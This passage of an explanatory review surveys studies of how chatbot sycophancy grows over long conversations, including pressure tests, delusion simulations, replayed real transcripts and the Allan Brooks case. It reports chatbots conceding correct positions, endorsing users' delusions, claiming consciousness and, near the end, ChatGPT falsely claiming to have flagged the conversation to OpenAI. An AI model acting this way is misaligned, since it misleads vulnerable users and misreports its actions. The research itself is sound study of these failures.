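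The user's tactics made a large difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave way by turn 5 in 50% of conversations when the user adapted its arguments, but in only 20% when the user followed a fixed script. The target's position weakened on 44.3% of turns where the user appealed to emotion, compared with 21.6% of turns where the user simply contradicted it. A collapse at turn 12 may therefore have happened only because the user had finally tried an argument that worked. In most of the collapses where Tang and colleagues could read the target's written reasoning, that reasoning still contained the correct position, so the target had usually conceded rather than made a mistake.

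More pressure doesn't always produce more agreement. In a test of medical sycophancy, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports a rate of 1.99% in single-turn exchanges and 8.69% in multi-turn ones when the user offered no evidence. When the user offered several fake sources, the single-turn rate rose to 3.08% but the multi-turn rate fell to 5.67%. The higher multi-turn rates could come from the user's extra chances to press, from the longer history or from both.

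### The same objection four times

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON Bench, a test with three scenarios. Its debate scenario is the experiment that comes closest to holding the user's message constant. The model has to defend a position while the user sends an identical message of disagreement four times. In the other two scenarios, the pressure changes. For example, a user defending a stereotype first cites personal experience, then other people's experiences, then a study or news article, and finally suggests that the trait is innate. The researchers ran the full test, which has 500 conversations of five turns each, on 17 models.

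The study's first measure, "turn of flip", is in effect the average number of replies before the model first abandons the expected position, with a maximum of five. Its second, "number of flips", counts how often the model's stance changes from one reply to the next, with a maximum of four. A model that slid steadily into agreement would flip once. In the debates, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 flipped 2.63 times on average, so it kept changing sides in response to the same objection. The 72-billion-parameter version almost never flipped. Neither pattern looks like a gradual rise in validation, but the measures record only which side each reply takes, so they can't detect growing warmth or praise.

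Hong and colleagues also report mixed results on alignment tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, though they conclude that it makes models more sycophantic. In the stereotype scenario, five of the six tuned models gave way sooner than their base versions, but in the false-assumption scenario, four of the six held out longer.

The debates come closer to measuring change from turn to turn. Among conversations in which the first reply took the assigned side, the researchers measured how often the second reply still did. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 94% for the base model and 45% for the tuned one. For the smallest Qwen it was 71% and 15%, and for the largest it was 89% and 100%. The per-turn account predicts a sharper drop in tuned models, but base models make a poor comparison here. They don't naturally hold conversations, so the researchers put sample dialogues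 in the prompt to make them act like assistants. When Tang and colleagues used the same technique on the base version of OLMo 3, it often repeated one reply, which counted as holding firm on the test. Tuning also includes more than training on approval.

Some of the failures occurred before the user had pressed the model, so they reflect a high initial level of sycophancy rather than an increase from turn to turn. The smallest tuned Qwen lasted an average of 0.72 replies in the stereotype scenario, which means that at least 28% of its conversations failed at the first reply.

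### Why most failures in FIGS come late

*FIGS* uses more natural conversations and tests for more than whether the model changes sides. In each of its 390 sycophancy scenarios, a simulated user sends five messages and gets five replies. An AI judge looks for several kinds of failure, including giving way without new evidence, slanted first judgments and disproportionate praise or blame. Changing position for a good reason doesn't count as a failure. With an ordinary system prompt, models failed from 26.2% of scenarios (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash).

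Four of the five replies come after the first, so an even spread would already put 80% of failures there, which makes the 94% mentioned earlier less striking. The full distribution is more informative:

| Share of quoted failures (%) | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All sycophancy, ordinary prompt | 6 | 17 | 20 | 26 | 31 |
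| All sycophancy, prompt that stresses accuracy | 6 | 14 | 17 | 30 | 33 |
| Giving way to pressure | 2 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 33 |
| Disproportionate praise or blame | 6 | 17 | 23 | 22 | 32 |
| First judgment slanted towards the user | 17 | 18 | 16 | 21 | 28 |
| Coldness or dismissiveness, ordinary prompt | 34 | 12 | 21 | 12 | 20 |

The failures come late and also become more serious. Of those quoted from the first reply, 14% were severe, compared with 28–31% of those quoted from the third reply onwards. The figures in the row for praise and blame, which is the most relevant to validation, also rise. The judge quoted the clearest failure rather than the earliest, so some may have started sooner than the table suggests. But the judge doesn't seem to favour late passages in general, since it often found coldness in the first reply.

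The simulated users are the most obvious reason for the late failures. Each follows a five-step plan that the researchers revised until the user could keep up the pressure after a careful reply. The researchers also built two versions of every scenario and preferred the one in which a test model failed. Only 2% of the failures in which a model gives way to pressure come in the first reply, because the pressure hasn't started by then. First judgments biased towards the user don't require pressure, and they are spread much more evenly across turns.

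The comparison between prompts also suggests that the timing of failures came largely from the scenarios. Telling the models to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate from 64.4% to 7.4% and lowered every other model's, but the timing of the remaining failures barely changed. Timing was also similar across all eight models, with 91–96% of quoted failures after the first reply. Different models with such different failure rates would be unlikely to share this timing unless it came largely from the scenarios. One result doesn't fit this explanation well. Average failure rates were almost the same in scenarios where the user accepts correction (46.5%) and those where the user presses repeatedly (48.6%). The researchers say that these labels didn't make the conversations harder in practice.

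### Models with no room to get worse

A flat curve can be as misleading as a rising one. Suppose a judge scores validation from 0 to 10 and a model's first reply gets 9.5. The score can then rise by only half a point, however strongly the model tends to escalate. This ceiling effect is most likely to hide a slope in the most sycophantic models. There can also be a floor effect. Once Llama's accuracy in TRUTH DECAY had fallen to 6%, four more rounds of pressure could lower it by at most 6 points.

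Ceilings also make strong models hard to compare. In the SYCON debates, o3-mini held its position for an average of 4.97 replies out of five. The debates were too short to show whether it would have given way at the sixth reply or lasted for 50. *SPINE* extends the conversation but stops as soon as the model gives way, so a model that agrees reluctantly gets the same result as one that goes on to call the user a visionary. To measure how validation changes from turn to turn, researchers need conversations that begin with moderate validation, and a scale that distinguishes mild agreement from extravagant praise.

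### Users who follow the chatbot's lead

A chatbot can also draw in a user who trusts it, unlike the stubborn user in the pressure tests. Spiral-Bench, created by Sam Paech, tests for this with 20-turn conversations about conspiracies, mania, AI consciousness and similar topics. One language model plays the user and another grades the chatbot's replies. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, adapted it to test the ChatGPT website as well as the API, which programmers use to access the models. They tried 14 of its opening messages with both GPT-4o and GPT-5 through each interface, for 56 conversations in total. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply.

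The simulated user's instructions described a trusting seeker who should let the chatbot lead the way into delusional thinking but shouldn't be the main instigator. So if the conversation got worse, the chatbot's replies had probably contributed. But the set-up also assumes that validation emboldens the user, which is the part of route B that most needs testing.

On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the user to outside help about equally often on average, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's started low and grew until near the end. The averages don't show that GPT-4o was offering less help just when a user sinking into a delusion would need more.

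On the website, the two models were close on delusion reinforcement and escalation for the first few turns, then diverged sharply in the second half of the conversation. The simulated user had the same instructions and opening messages with each model, so a user who was going to escalate anyway can't explain the divergence. But a small, constant difference between the models could have caused it if the user built on every reply. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have reinforced the same message more strongly at turn 15 than at turn 2.

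GPT-4o's curve also depended on the interface. Through the API it started with much more delusion reinforcement and escalation than on the website, but after turn 15 the two were level. Someone testing only the API might have concluded that GPT-4o was bad from the start, and missed how the website version, which most people used, changed over the conversation. Results from a single interface may also change over time. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour through the API, and by October the ratio had reversed.

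The paper gives averages for sycophancy, which it defines as overt praise or flattery. On the website, GPT-4o scored 1.66 per reply and GPT-5 scored 0.78, with each instance weighted from 1 to 3 by its strength. Some of the graders' notes describe a rise. According to one, GPT-4o "would become more and more sycophantic" in a conversation about a conspiracy. According to another, it spent five turns calming the user down and recommending professional help, then began to escalate rapidly at around turn 7. These notes are suggestive, but the two human graders agreed poorly on sycophancy (their scores had a correlation of only 0.21). They agreed much better on referrals to help (0.68), so the curves for referrals are more reliable than a curve for sycophancy would be.

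### Rising delusional language on the user's side

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) measured the user's language instead of the chatbot's. They collected posts by 1,166 people who had each written at least 100 times in Reddit communities about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. For comparison, they matched these people with others who posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering. They gave a language model five of each person's posts and had it imitate that person in a conversation with GPT-5 or a small Llama or Qwen model. The conversations lasted 34 turns by the paper's count, although its sample dialogues contain 17 messages from each side.

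A classifier then scored each user message from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language. The score rose by about 0.02 per turn with all three chatbots among users imitating the first group, and fell by about 0.013 among the comparison users. The difference persisted in conversations of 20 and 50 turns.

These slopes describe users, so they can't show that the chatbots became more validating. In one sample dialogue, a user imagines another life that feels more real than her own. In its first reply, GPT-5 calls this beautiful and suggests that such visions can be an inner truth. By the end, she describes an imaginary café as a place she is slowly returning to, and the chatbot agrees that it feels real. Her claim has clearly grown stronger, but the chatbot was so affirming at the start that it is hard to say how much its validation increased.

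The simulation might also produce these trends by itself. The model playing the user had the same five posts in its prompt at every turn, so it might have drifted towards their subject matter whatever the chatbot wrote. That drift would make delusion-related scores rise in one group and fall in the other, as they did.

A second experiment makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Before each reply, the researchers told the chatbot the user's current "delusion score" and instructed it to respond accordingly. The users' scores then fell by 0.017 to 0.019 per turn instead of rising. Because only the chatbot's instructions had changed, its replies must have influenced the simulated users' language. This supports the half of route B in which validation leads to bigger claims, at least for users played by a language model, but leaves open whether bigger claims get more validation. The chatbot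 may not have needed the score, since the words "delusion score" were themselves a warning, and a general instruction to watch for delusions might have worked as well.

### Models that intervene more as distress grows

Some models become more careful as a conversation gets worse. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in 16-turn conversations with simulated users. Each user's distress grew on a fixed schedule, from none at the start to thoughts of self-harm or harming others in the last four turns. Each user had two versions, one with a delusion and one without, and both began with the same calm messages. The researchers recorded how often the chatbot directed the user to professional or other support.

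The models intervened more as distress grew in users without a delusion, but their responses to deluded users differed. Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened in 67% of conversations with deluded users as soon as the user showed mild distress, and in nearly all of them by turn 8. Intervention rates for two smaller open models, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 30B, stayed close to zero throughout. In the final phase, OLMo intervened in 8.3% of its replies to deluded users and 37.2% of its replies to the others. The deluded users were in just as much danger, so the delusion itself was making OLMo less likely to intervene.

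For several models, this slope is the opposite of what the per-turn account predicts. It also counts against any simple claim that safeguards weaken as conversations get longer, at least over 16 turns. But like the experiments that found a decline, this study can't separate the effect of a late turn from that of a more distressed user. The users' messages became more alarming on schedule, so a model with a fixed policy of responding to alarming messages would produce the same curve. The researchers varied how quickly distress grew, and this made almost no difference, but the most dangerous messages always came in the last four turns. A reply can also give the number of a crisis line and still endorse the user's mission, so an intervention doesn't rule out validation.

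One result in the study suggests that earlier replies matter. In conversations with deluded users, longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises were correlated with fewer interventions (−0.44). In conversations without a delusion, they were correlated with slightly more (+0.26). Aquilina and colleagues suggest that every unchallenged premise adds to a "narrative debt" that makes it harder for the model to step in later. The correlation could also arise even without such a debt, because a model that accepts delusions at turn 5 tends to accept them at turn 13 as well. Editing the model's earlier replies and rerunning the final message would distinguish between the two explanations.

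### Simulated users agree too easily

Apart from the fixed scripts, all of these experiments use a language model to play the user, and simulated users may differ from people in ways that affect how validation changes from turn to turn. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared the two by scoring both sides of each conversation for sycophancy at every turn. It included 505 people whose conversations had at least three user turns. Their sycophancy towards the chatbot rose only slightly as the conversation went on. Simulated users became highly sycophantic as soon as they had a reply to agree with, and their sycophancy kept rising after that. Overall, the people were less sycophantic than the chatbots they talked to, and the simulated users were more sycophantic than theirs.

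This matters most for the studies of delusion, where the user's readiness to be led helps drive the conversation. Someone who welcomes every compliment enthusiastically will feed a loop that a more sceptical person would interrupt, so these simulations may exaggerate route B. But the bias can run the other way. The simulated users in *PRISM-X* also sought a close relationship with the chatbot at a high, steady rate regardless of how it responded, and the chatbot gradually disengaged. A real person might have noticed the distance and changed the subject, or tried harder to re-engage it. Because each side reacts to the other, these differences can build up, so simulated conversations may become less realistic the longer they run.

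## What drives the rise

Some studies better separate the effects of the user's messages, the chatbot's earlier replies and the length of the text. They either fix the conversation history in advance or estimate how strongly the user and the chatbot influence each other. They show that history can change a chatbot's answer to the same message, but none of the explanations fits their results by itself.

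### Real conversations, replayed

For DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues used chat transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. They cut the transcripts into windows of up to 20 messages and selected 589 that clearly showed at least one of 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest in the user. The model under test reads the real conversation up to a given user message and writes the next reply. A judge model scores that reply, the software discards it, and the test moves on to the next user message in the original transcript. Every model therefore answers the same messages after the same history, and its replies don't affect later turns.

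To study the effect of length, the researchers placed up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before a window, using only one model, GPT-5.4. With 350 added messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of its replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0% with none added. The two figures may not cover the same conversations, because only long ones have 350 earlier messages to add. The researchers published checks on a constant set of windows for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm. The self-harm windows came from only six people.

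A longer history usually contains more bad replies as well as more text. To separate the two, Moore and colleagues fitted an equation to the results for each group of behaviours:

chance of the behaviour = α + β₁ · (N/100) + β₂ · (p/0.1)

Here N is the number of added messages, and p is the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that showed the behaviour. The coefficient β₁ estimates the effect of 100 more messages with p held constant.

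| Group of behaviours | Effect of 100 more messages on GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Relationship (professing love, friendship or a unique bond) | about +6 points |
| Delusional (endorsing delusions, claiming sentience or false abilities, mystical themes) | about +4 points |
| Discouraging self-harm or violence | about −4 points |
| Sycophancy (praise, claims of grand significance, dismissing counterevidence and similar) | not distinguishable from zero |
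| Facilitating self-harm or violence | not distinguishable from zero |

### A flat result for sycophancy

Within the per-turn account, the sycophancy result counts mainly against route C, in which validation rises with length even if the earlier replies were cool. If that were happening, more messages should have raised sycophancy at any given value of p. Route A works through the warmth of the earlier replies, which the equation holds roughly constant, so it predicts a flat result, as does self-consistency. The result is also compatible with route B, since the user's messages were fixed.

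The pattern fits weakened safeguards a little better. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm less often as the conversation history grew, without becoming measurably more flattering. But weakened safeguards wouldn't obviously make a model profess more love for its user, which was the largest change.

The study's measure of sycophancy may also miss some changes. It combines five behaviours, which GPT-5.4 showed at very different rates with short histories: it affirmed the user in 61.7% of the relevant replies but dismissed counterevidence in only 0.2%. An average could hide a rise in one behaviour and a fall in another. The study also records only whether a reply shows a behaviour, not how strongly, so a model that moved from "nice work" to three paragraphs of praise would get the same score for affirmation. Endorsing a delusion is plainly unwarranted validation, but the study counts it in the delusional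 group, where GPT-5.4 did get worse. However, GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions in only 1.2% of the relevant replies with short histories, so most of that group's rise probably came from its other behaviours.

The choice of transcripts also limits the result. For each behaviour, the researchers started with the windows where it was most frequent, so the earlier messages they added probably showed less of it. The equation is meant to correct for this, but it gives a reply from 300 messages ago the same weight as the last one, so it corrects poorly if recent replies matter most. GPT-4o also wrote about 64% of the chatbot messages in the selected windows, and GPT-5.4 might never have steered a conversation into such a state by itself. The experiment therefore shows how GPT-5.4 behaves when it continues an already delusional conversation, not how its own validation would grow in a new one.

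### The same history, different models

The replays are more informative about self-consistency. If models simply continued in the manner of the transcript, they should all have behaved much like the chatbots that wrote it. They didn't, even with the standard short histories:

| Share of relevant replies (%) | Affirms the user | Claims grand significance | Endorses a delusion | Discourages self-harm |
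|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 97.9 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 45.1 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 76.6 | 49.1 | 62.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.8 | 33.3 | 32.1 | 37.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.8 | 22.3 | 12.3 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.7 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 70.0 |

The original chatbots did worse than the tested models partly because the researchers picked excerpts where the originals had behaved badly. Even GPT-4o did better when it answered the same messages again. The tests also lacked the memory and system prompts behind the original chats. Neither factor explains the differences among the tested models, which all read the same text. Grok 4.20, for example, endorsed delusions about 50 times as often as GPT-5.4.

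Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) found in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* that conversation history can even push models in opposite directions. One researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5. By the end, the chatbot had adopted the name Anima and claimed to be developing consciousness, and Lee thought he could edit reality. The researchers then sent 12 new messages from Lee to five models, including either none of the earlier conversation, its first 50 turns or all 116. In one message, Lee proposed stopping his psychiatric medication. Human raters who didn't know which model had written each reply scored it from 0 to 3 on four kinds of risk, including accepting the delusion as true, and four kinds of safety, including challenging it.

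GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 with half the history and 2.12 with all of it. When asked whether it was conscious, it said no without the history but called itself an emergent mind after the full conversation. Gemini 3 Pro's risk score rose from 0.90 to 2.08. But GPT-5.2's fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after the first 50 turns, while its safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then slipped to 2.47 with the full history, when it sometimes accepted parts of the delusion to argue against acting on them.

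Lee's last message was identical each time, so neither constant sycophancy nor a user who leads the conversation can fully explain GPT-4o's result. GPT-5.2's result counts against the claim that long histories inevitably weaken safeguards. With no history, GPT-5.2 tended to interpret Lee's statements as metaphor or philosophy, but after fifty turns it had evidence that he was unwell and used it. Claude even treated the earlier replies as its own mistakes and apologised for them, rather than staying consistent with them.

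The result also limits what the per-turn account can explain. GPT-5.2 was probably trained partly on approval, given what OpenAI has said about its reward signals, yet it became more critical as the delusion grew. Approval training alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make validation rise, though it may do so when other training fails to counteract it.

The study used one conversation and, in nearly all cases, one reply per model and message. The conversation's later turns were more extreme than its earlier ones, and the study had no long, calm conversation for comparison, so the results show the effect of a delusional history rather than of length.

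Nicholls and colleagues scored praise separately from acceptance of the delusion, and the two didn't consistently rise and fall together. Praise was fairly low in all five models and absent from some of the most harmful replies. For example, a chatbot can accept a man's belief that he lives in a simulation by helping him catalogue its "glitches", without praising him. This may be why DelusionEval found more delusional behaviour but no clear change in a sycophancy score made up largely of praise and similar behaviours. It also fits Aquilina and colleagues' finding that models intervened less after long runs of replies that accepted a deluded user's premises. A study that measured only compliments could miss much of the validation that the per-turn account is meant to explain.

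### Stories and profiles

Some models may validate a delusion because they treat it as fiction. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 for risk with no conversation history, the highest of the five models in Nicholls and colleagues' study. When Lee professed his love in a single message, Grok replied that it had no emotions. When the researchers added the name Anima and some shared discoveries to that message, it declared its love in return. In its written reasoning, Grok sometimes noted that the user seemed to be role-playing, but it never asked whether this was so. Moore and colleagues found similar reasoning in a Qwen model, which reasoned that it could be "alive" within the story but shouldn't claim real sentience.

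These cues accumulate over a long delusional conversation, so a model could gradually start telling a story even if it wasn't rewarded for warmth and didn't copy its own tone. The remedy would also differ from the one for flattery, because the model might stop telling the story if it checked whether the user was serious.

A model can also become more agreeable because it has learned about its user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) tested models with two weeks of real chats from 38 people. Context usually increased agreement sycophancy, the paper's term for overly affirmative replies. Memory profiles increased it most, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Profiles of invented users had a similar effect in the experiments described earlier. A profile mostly describes the user, so the model has few of its own past compliments to imitate.

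Jain and Park also measured how much models mirrored a user's point of view. Mirroring increased only when a model could accurately infer that point of view from the context. It should therefore rise early in a chat, as the user reveals more, and level off once the model has little left to learn. Route A would produce a similar curve, but here no one's standard for warmth would have changed.

### A chatbot's influence on itself

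*The Dynamics of Delusion* estimates how strongly users' and chatbots' messages each affect later messages. It uses 390,447 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. These logs are largely the same as DelusionEval's, so the two studies aren't independent. A language model labelled 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users' messages as endorsing a delusion.

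The statistical model treats each delusional message as a push that raises the chance of further delusional messages and then fades. For each of four pathways, such as user to chatbot, it keeps a running total z of past pushes:

z(t) = e^(−λ) · (z(t−1) + u(t))

Here u(t) counts new delusional messages from the source, and λ sets how fast their influence fades. A coefficient β converts the total, z, into a change in the log-odds of a delusional message. The log-odds for a chatbot reply are a baseline plus one β·z term for the user's messages and another for the chatbot's own.

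The table gives the published half-lives and average influence, and the immediate effect calculated from the estimates of β and λ. The half-life is the number of messages the influenced side sends before a push loses half its strength.

| Pathway | Effect of one delusional message on the odds of the next | Half-life | Average influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | × 3.5 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
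| Chatbot to itself | × 2.6 | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| User to self | × 2.1 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to user | × 1.7 | 0.81 | 0.38 |

A user's delusional message has the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect has almost gone two replies later. A delusional reply from the chatbot still raises the odds of another by a factor of about 1.4 five replies later. Because the chatbots also produced more delusional messages than the users did, their influence on their own later replies added up to the strongest effect overall. *The Assistant Axis* found that the latest user message explained most of a model's position, which seems to conflict with this result. Both findings can hold, because a user's message can have the most influence on the next reply even when the chatbot's own replies have the most influence over the long run.

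Removing the chatbot's influence on the user made the statistical model fit much worse. This result, this time from real people, supports the half of route B in which validation emboldens the user.

By a rough calculation from these estimates, a typical chatbot's self-influence prolongs a run of delusional replies but can't sustain it without the user's help. If the chatbot endorses delusions in a share p of its recent replies and the user endorses none, the log-odds that its next reply does so are about −2.57 + 3.95p. With average estimates, the only stable value of p is about 10%, so a burst of delusional replies would die down. If every user message were delusional, p would settle at about 94%. For a chatbot whose self-influence was one standard deviation above average, p would have a second stable value of about 88% even without the user's help, and the delusion could continue until a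 run of ordinary replies broke it.

These are observational data, and anything that persists in a conversation can look like self-influence. Suppose a user asks for a sacred history of the universe and then types "go on" ten times. Those ten messages contain no endorsement, so the statistical model would attribute the chatbot's continuing mysticism to the chatbot, although the user asked for it. The labelling model also read the three preceding messages as context, which could have made neighbouring labels more alike. Finally, the statistical model keeps the strength of each pathway fixed throughout a conversation, so its estimates can't show whether a chatbot becomes easier to influence as a chat gets longer.

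The paper contrasts self-consistency with sycophancy, which it treats more narrowly than usual, as the influence between user and chatbot. In the usual sense, a chatbot that endorses a delusion because it has done so before is still sycophantic, since it is validating its user against the facts. The finding concerns how sycophancy persists, not why the chatbot first endorsed the delusion.

### Corrections that wear off

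If a chatbot's past replies make it more likely to give similar ones, a single correction should wear off. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, reports this in small experiments with simulated users and three models: Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model. Luthra told the model at turn 4 to be honest, told it that its engagement had made the user more confident, or asked it partway through to assess its own conduct. Each intervention produced open disagreement, but once the simulated user returned to the original theme, the models drifted back to affirming it within a few turns.

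The models correctly criticised the same claims when Luthra presented them outside the conversation, so they weren't simply ignorant. Gemini 3 Pro behaved similarly in Nicholls and colleagues' study, where it encouraged Lee's delusion but accurately described its own failures once a message revealed that the conversation was a test. Luthra also removed the emotional content from the conversations and, separately, varied how senior the user claimed to be. Neither change had a clear effect, though each result comes from a small sample and a single model.

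Luthra suggests that the models follow their own earlier validating replies, which a brief correction can't outweigh, but describes this explanation as untested. The estimates in *The Dynamics of Delusion* are compatible with it. In that paper's model, a candid reply has no influence of its own and the influence of earlier replies fades by one step, so the chatbot's accumulated influence on itself would fall by only about 24%. But the study didn't measure the effect of corrections, which might be larger.

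The relapse could have other causes. The models drifted back when the user resumed the earlier line of conversation, so they may have been following the user. A model that criticises a claim in isolation might also affirm it to someone who believes it, even in the first reply of a new chat. Sending the user's exact message in a new chat would be a fairer comparison.

Route A also predicts a relapse. Under this account, a candid reply resets the standard for warmth, and sycophancy then rises again at its original pace. Self-consistency predicts that sycophancy will return faster than it first rose, because the old compliments are still in the transcript. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by inserting the correction at turn 30 instead of turn 4 and measuring how quickly sycophancy returns.

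### Reward and self-consistency as one cause

The per-turn account is compatible with self-consistency carrying validation from turn to turn. Approval training may have produced the first compliment, and the model's tendency to continue its own text may have produced later ones. On this view, self-consistency continues an effect that reward started, so evidence for it does not count against the per-turn account.

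Approval training and a model's learning from its own replies can together produce a rise that neither produces alone. In the earlier invented example, a model learns from its own replies whether it is a flatterer, and its average validation rate stays at 54%. Suppose approval training doubles the odds of validation in every reply. The average rate would stay at 70% if the model ignored its earlier replies, but if it learns from them, the rate rises from 70% at the first reply to 79% by the tenth. This happens because training makes the model validate more often than it predicts it will, and the extra validation becomes evidence that it is a flatterer. The rise would disappear if the model had also learned to account for the effect of training on its replies.

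Training on rater approval could also strengthen a model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies. A rater may find a chatbot unreliable if it calls a plan brilliant at turn 4 and hopeless at turn 20. If raters mark down such reversals, scoring one reply at a time would teach the model to stand by its earlier praise. Models given the same transcripts differ greatly in how strongly the earlier tone affects their replies. This effect therefore isn't a fixed property of all language models, but the differences don't show which part of training changed it.

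The defence succeeds only in part. In the example, validation rises because of approval training, not because replies are scored separately. Rewarding total approval over a conversation would also credit an early compliment for the later ones it made more likely, so validation could rise more steeply. The combined explanation therefore supports the claim that approval training can make sycophancy grow, but the reward's short horizon at most fails to prevent that growth.

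### Swapping the histories

An experiment could separate the two stages by having one model start a conversation and another continue it. It would use two copies of a model, identical except that only one had been trained on approval. Each copy would write the first ten replies to the same fixed user messages, then the eleventh reply in both resulting conversations. For comparison, each copy would also answer the eleventh message in a fresh chat.

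If approval training only makes the early replies warmer and ordinary self-consistency causes the later rise, the rise should depend on which copy wrote the history. Both copies should become more validating after the trained copy's ten replies, with their odds of validating increasing by the same factor. If training changed how the model responds to a warm history, as in route A or through raters who punish reversals, the rise should depend on which copy continues the conversation, with the trained copy's validation increasing more than the untrained copy's after the same ten replies. Both effects could occur at once, and the design would measure the size of each.

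The replay studies cover half of this experiment, since they gave many models the same history. But those models differed in far more than approval training, and none of the studies compared histories written by the two copies. Even the full experiment would not show whether the reward horizon matters, because neither copy would have been trained on conversation-level reward.

With open models, researchers could also try to block the user's influence inside the model. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied three small models that answered a factual question correctly until the user stated a wrong answer. They traced the change to a set of attention heads, components that move information from one part of the text to another. Disabling these heads removed much of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.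 When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads was responsible.

If disabling such heads late in a conversation left the validation in place, the user's stated opinions would be an unlikely cause, and the model's own earlier replies would become a more likely one. The method would need considerable work before it could test this, because Chen and colleagues studied short factual exchanges, and different heads may respond to a user's excitement or to the model's own past praise.

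## The 2025 reports of reinforced delusions and the chat logs behind them

In the summer of 2025, The New York Times described two men, Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, who developed delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT. Cases like theirs are a major reason people suspect that chatbots grow more flattering as a conversation goes on. If the per-turn account is right, the praise in these conversations should have increased in many small steps. If it jumped when the topic changed, or was high from the first reply, the rival explanations fit better. It also matters whether the user or the chatbot first made the grand claims, because a chatbot that only follows its user has no tendency of its own to become more flattering.

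### Allan Brooks and the question about pi

Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had used ChatGPT for a couple of years without trouble. He told NPR that he had asked it whether his dog would die after eating shepherd's pie and had requested weight-loss tips, which he never followed (Michigan Public, 2026). Futurism reports that he also used it for recipes and financial advice. In May 2025 he asked it about pi. The conversation moved to the nature of mathematics and reality, and ChatGPT soon told him that he was creating a new framework for understanding the world.

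The exchange took about 300 hours over roughly three weeks and ran to more than a million words. Nolan (2025) recounts in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* how ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had found a formula with limitless potential, that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger, and that its fate depended on what he did next. Brooks had no history of mental illness. He broke free of these beliefs with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

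As far as the reporting shows, Brooks asked a question about pi and ChatGPT introduced the grandiose claims. His question contained no claim about himself, so a chatbot that only matched its user would have had little to match. That counts against the user-leads explanation, at least for the beginning of the conversation. But the public accounts leave out the messages between his question and ChatGPT's first mention of a framework, and Brooks may have proposed an idea of his own in them.

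The reporting is even vaguer about how fast the praise rose. "Soon" could mean five replies or two hundred. If it means five, a steep climb would be hard to tell from a sudden jump.

The only published count comes from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the transcripts with Brooks's permission. He ran them through classifiers that OpenAI had developed and released as part of its research with MIT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed Brooks's "uniqueness".

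Those totals aren't broken down by stage, but they do limit how large a steady rise could have been. No share can exceed 100%, so if agreement rose in a straight line and averaged 85%, it must have started at 70% or higher. On the same assumption, affirmations of uniqueness must have started at 80% or higher. The totals don't rule out a fast early rise. If ChatGPT had agreed in only 10% of the first twentieth of its messages and in 89% of the rest, the average would still be 85%.

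Route A, in which approval depends on what the user is used to, predicts such a curve. With the invented numbers from earlier, validation passes 90% of its ceiling at the 25th reply, so it would stay near that ceiling for almost all of a three-week conversation. Adler's totals therefore fit route A about as well as they fit a chatbot that was sycophantic from its first reply. A count for the first few dozen replies after the question about pi could distinguish between these two explanations.

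Like the labels in DelusionEval, the classifiers' outputs are only yes or no, so the praise could have grown stronger for weeks while the count stayed flat. The 85% figure also needs a baseline, since it would be unremarkable if the same classifiers flagged 80% of messages in any friendly chat.

Near the end of the episode, when Brooks began to doubt his discoveries, ChatGPT at first kept trying to convince him that they were valid. A chatbot that simply followed its user would have dropped them, so ChatGPT seems to have been staying consistent with its own earlier claims. Brooks then demanded that it report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it would escalate the conversation for review, and then claimed to have submitted several critical flags, although it could do neither. By then it was telling Brooks what he now wanted to hear. A classifier for agreement might score this reply much like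 the ones that praised his formula, even though the chatbot was now agreeing with the opposite view.

Gemini helped Brooks out of his delusion, which fits the explanations in which the transcript causes the sycophancy, since Gemini hadn't written any of it. But Gemini is also a different model, and Brooks may have phrased his question to it more sceptically.

### Eugene Torres and the simulation

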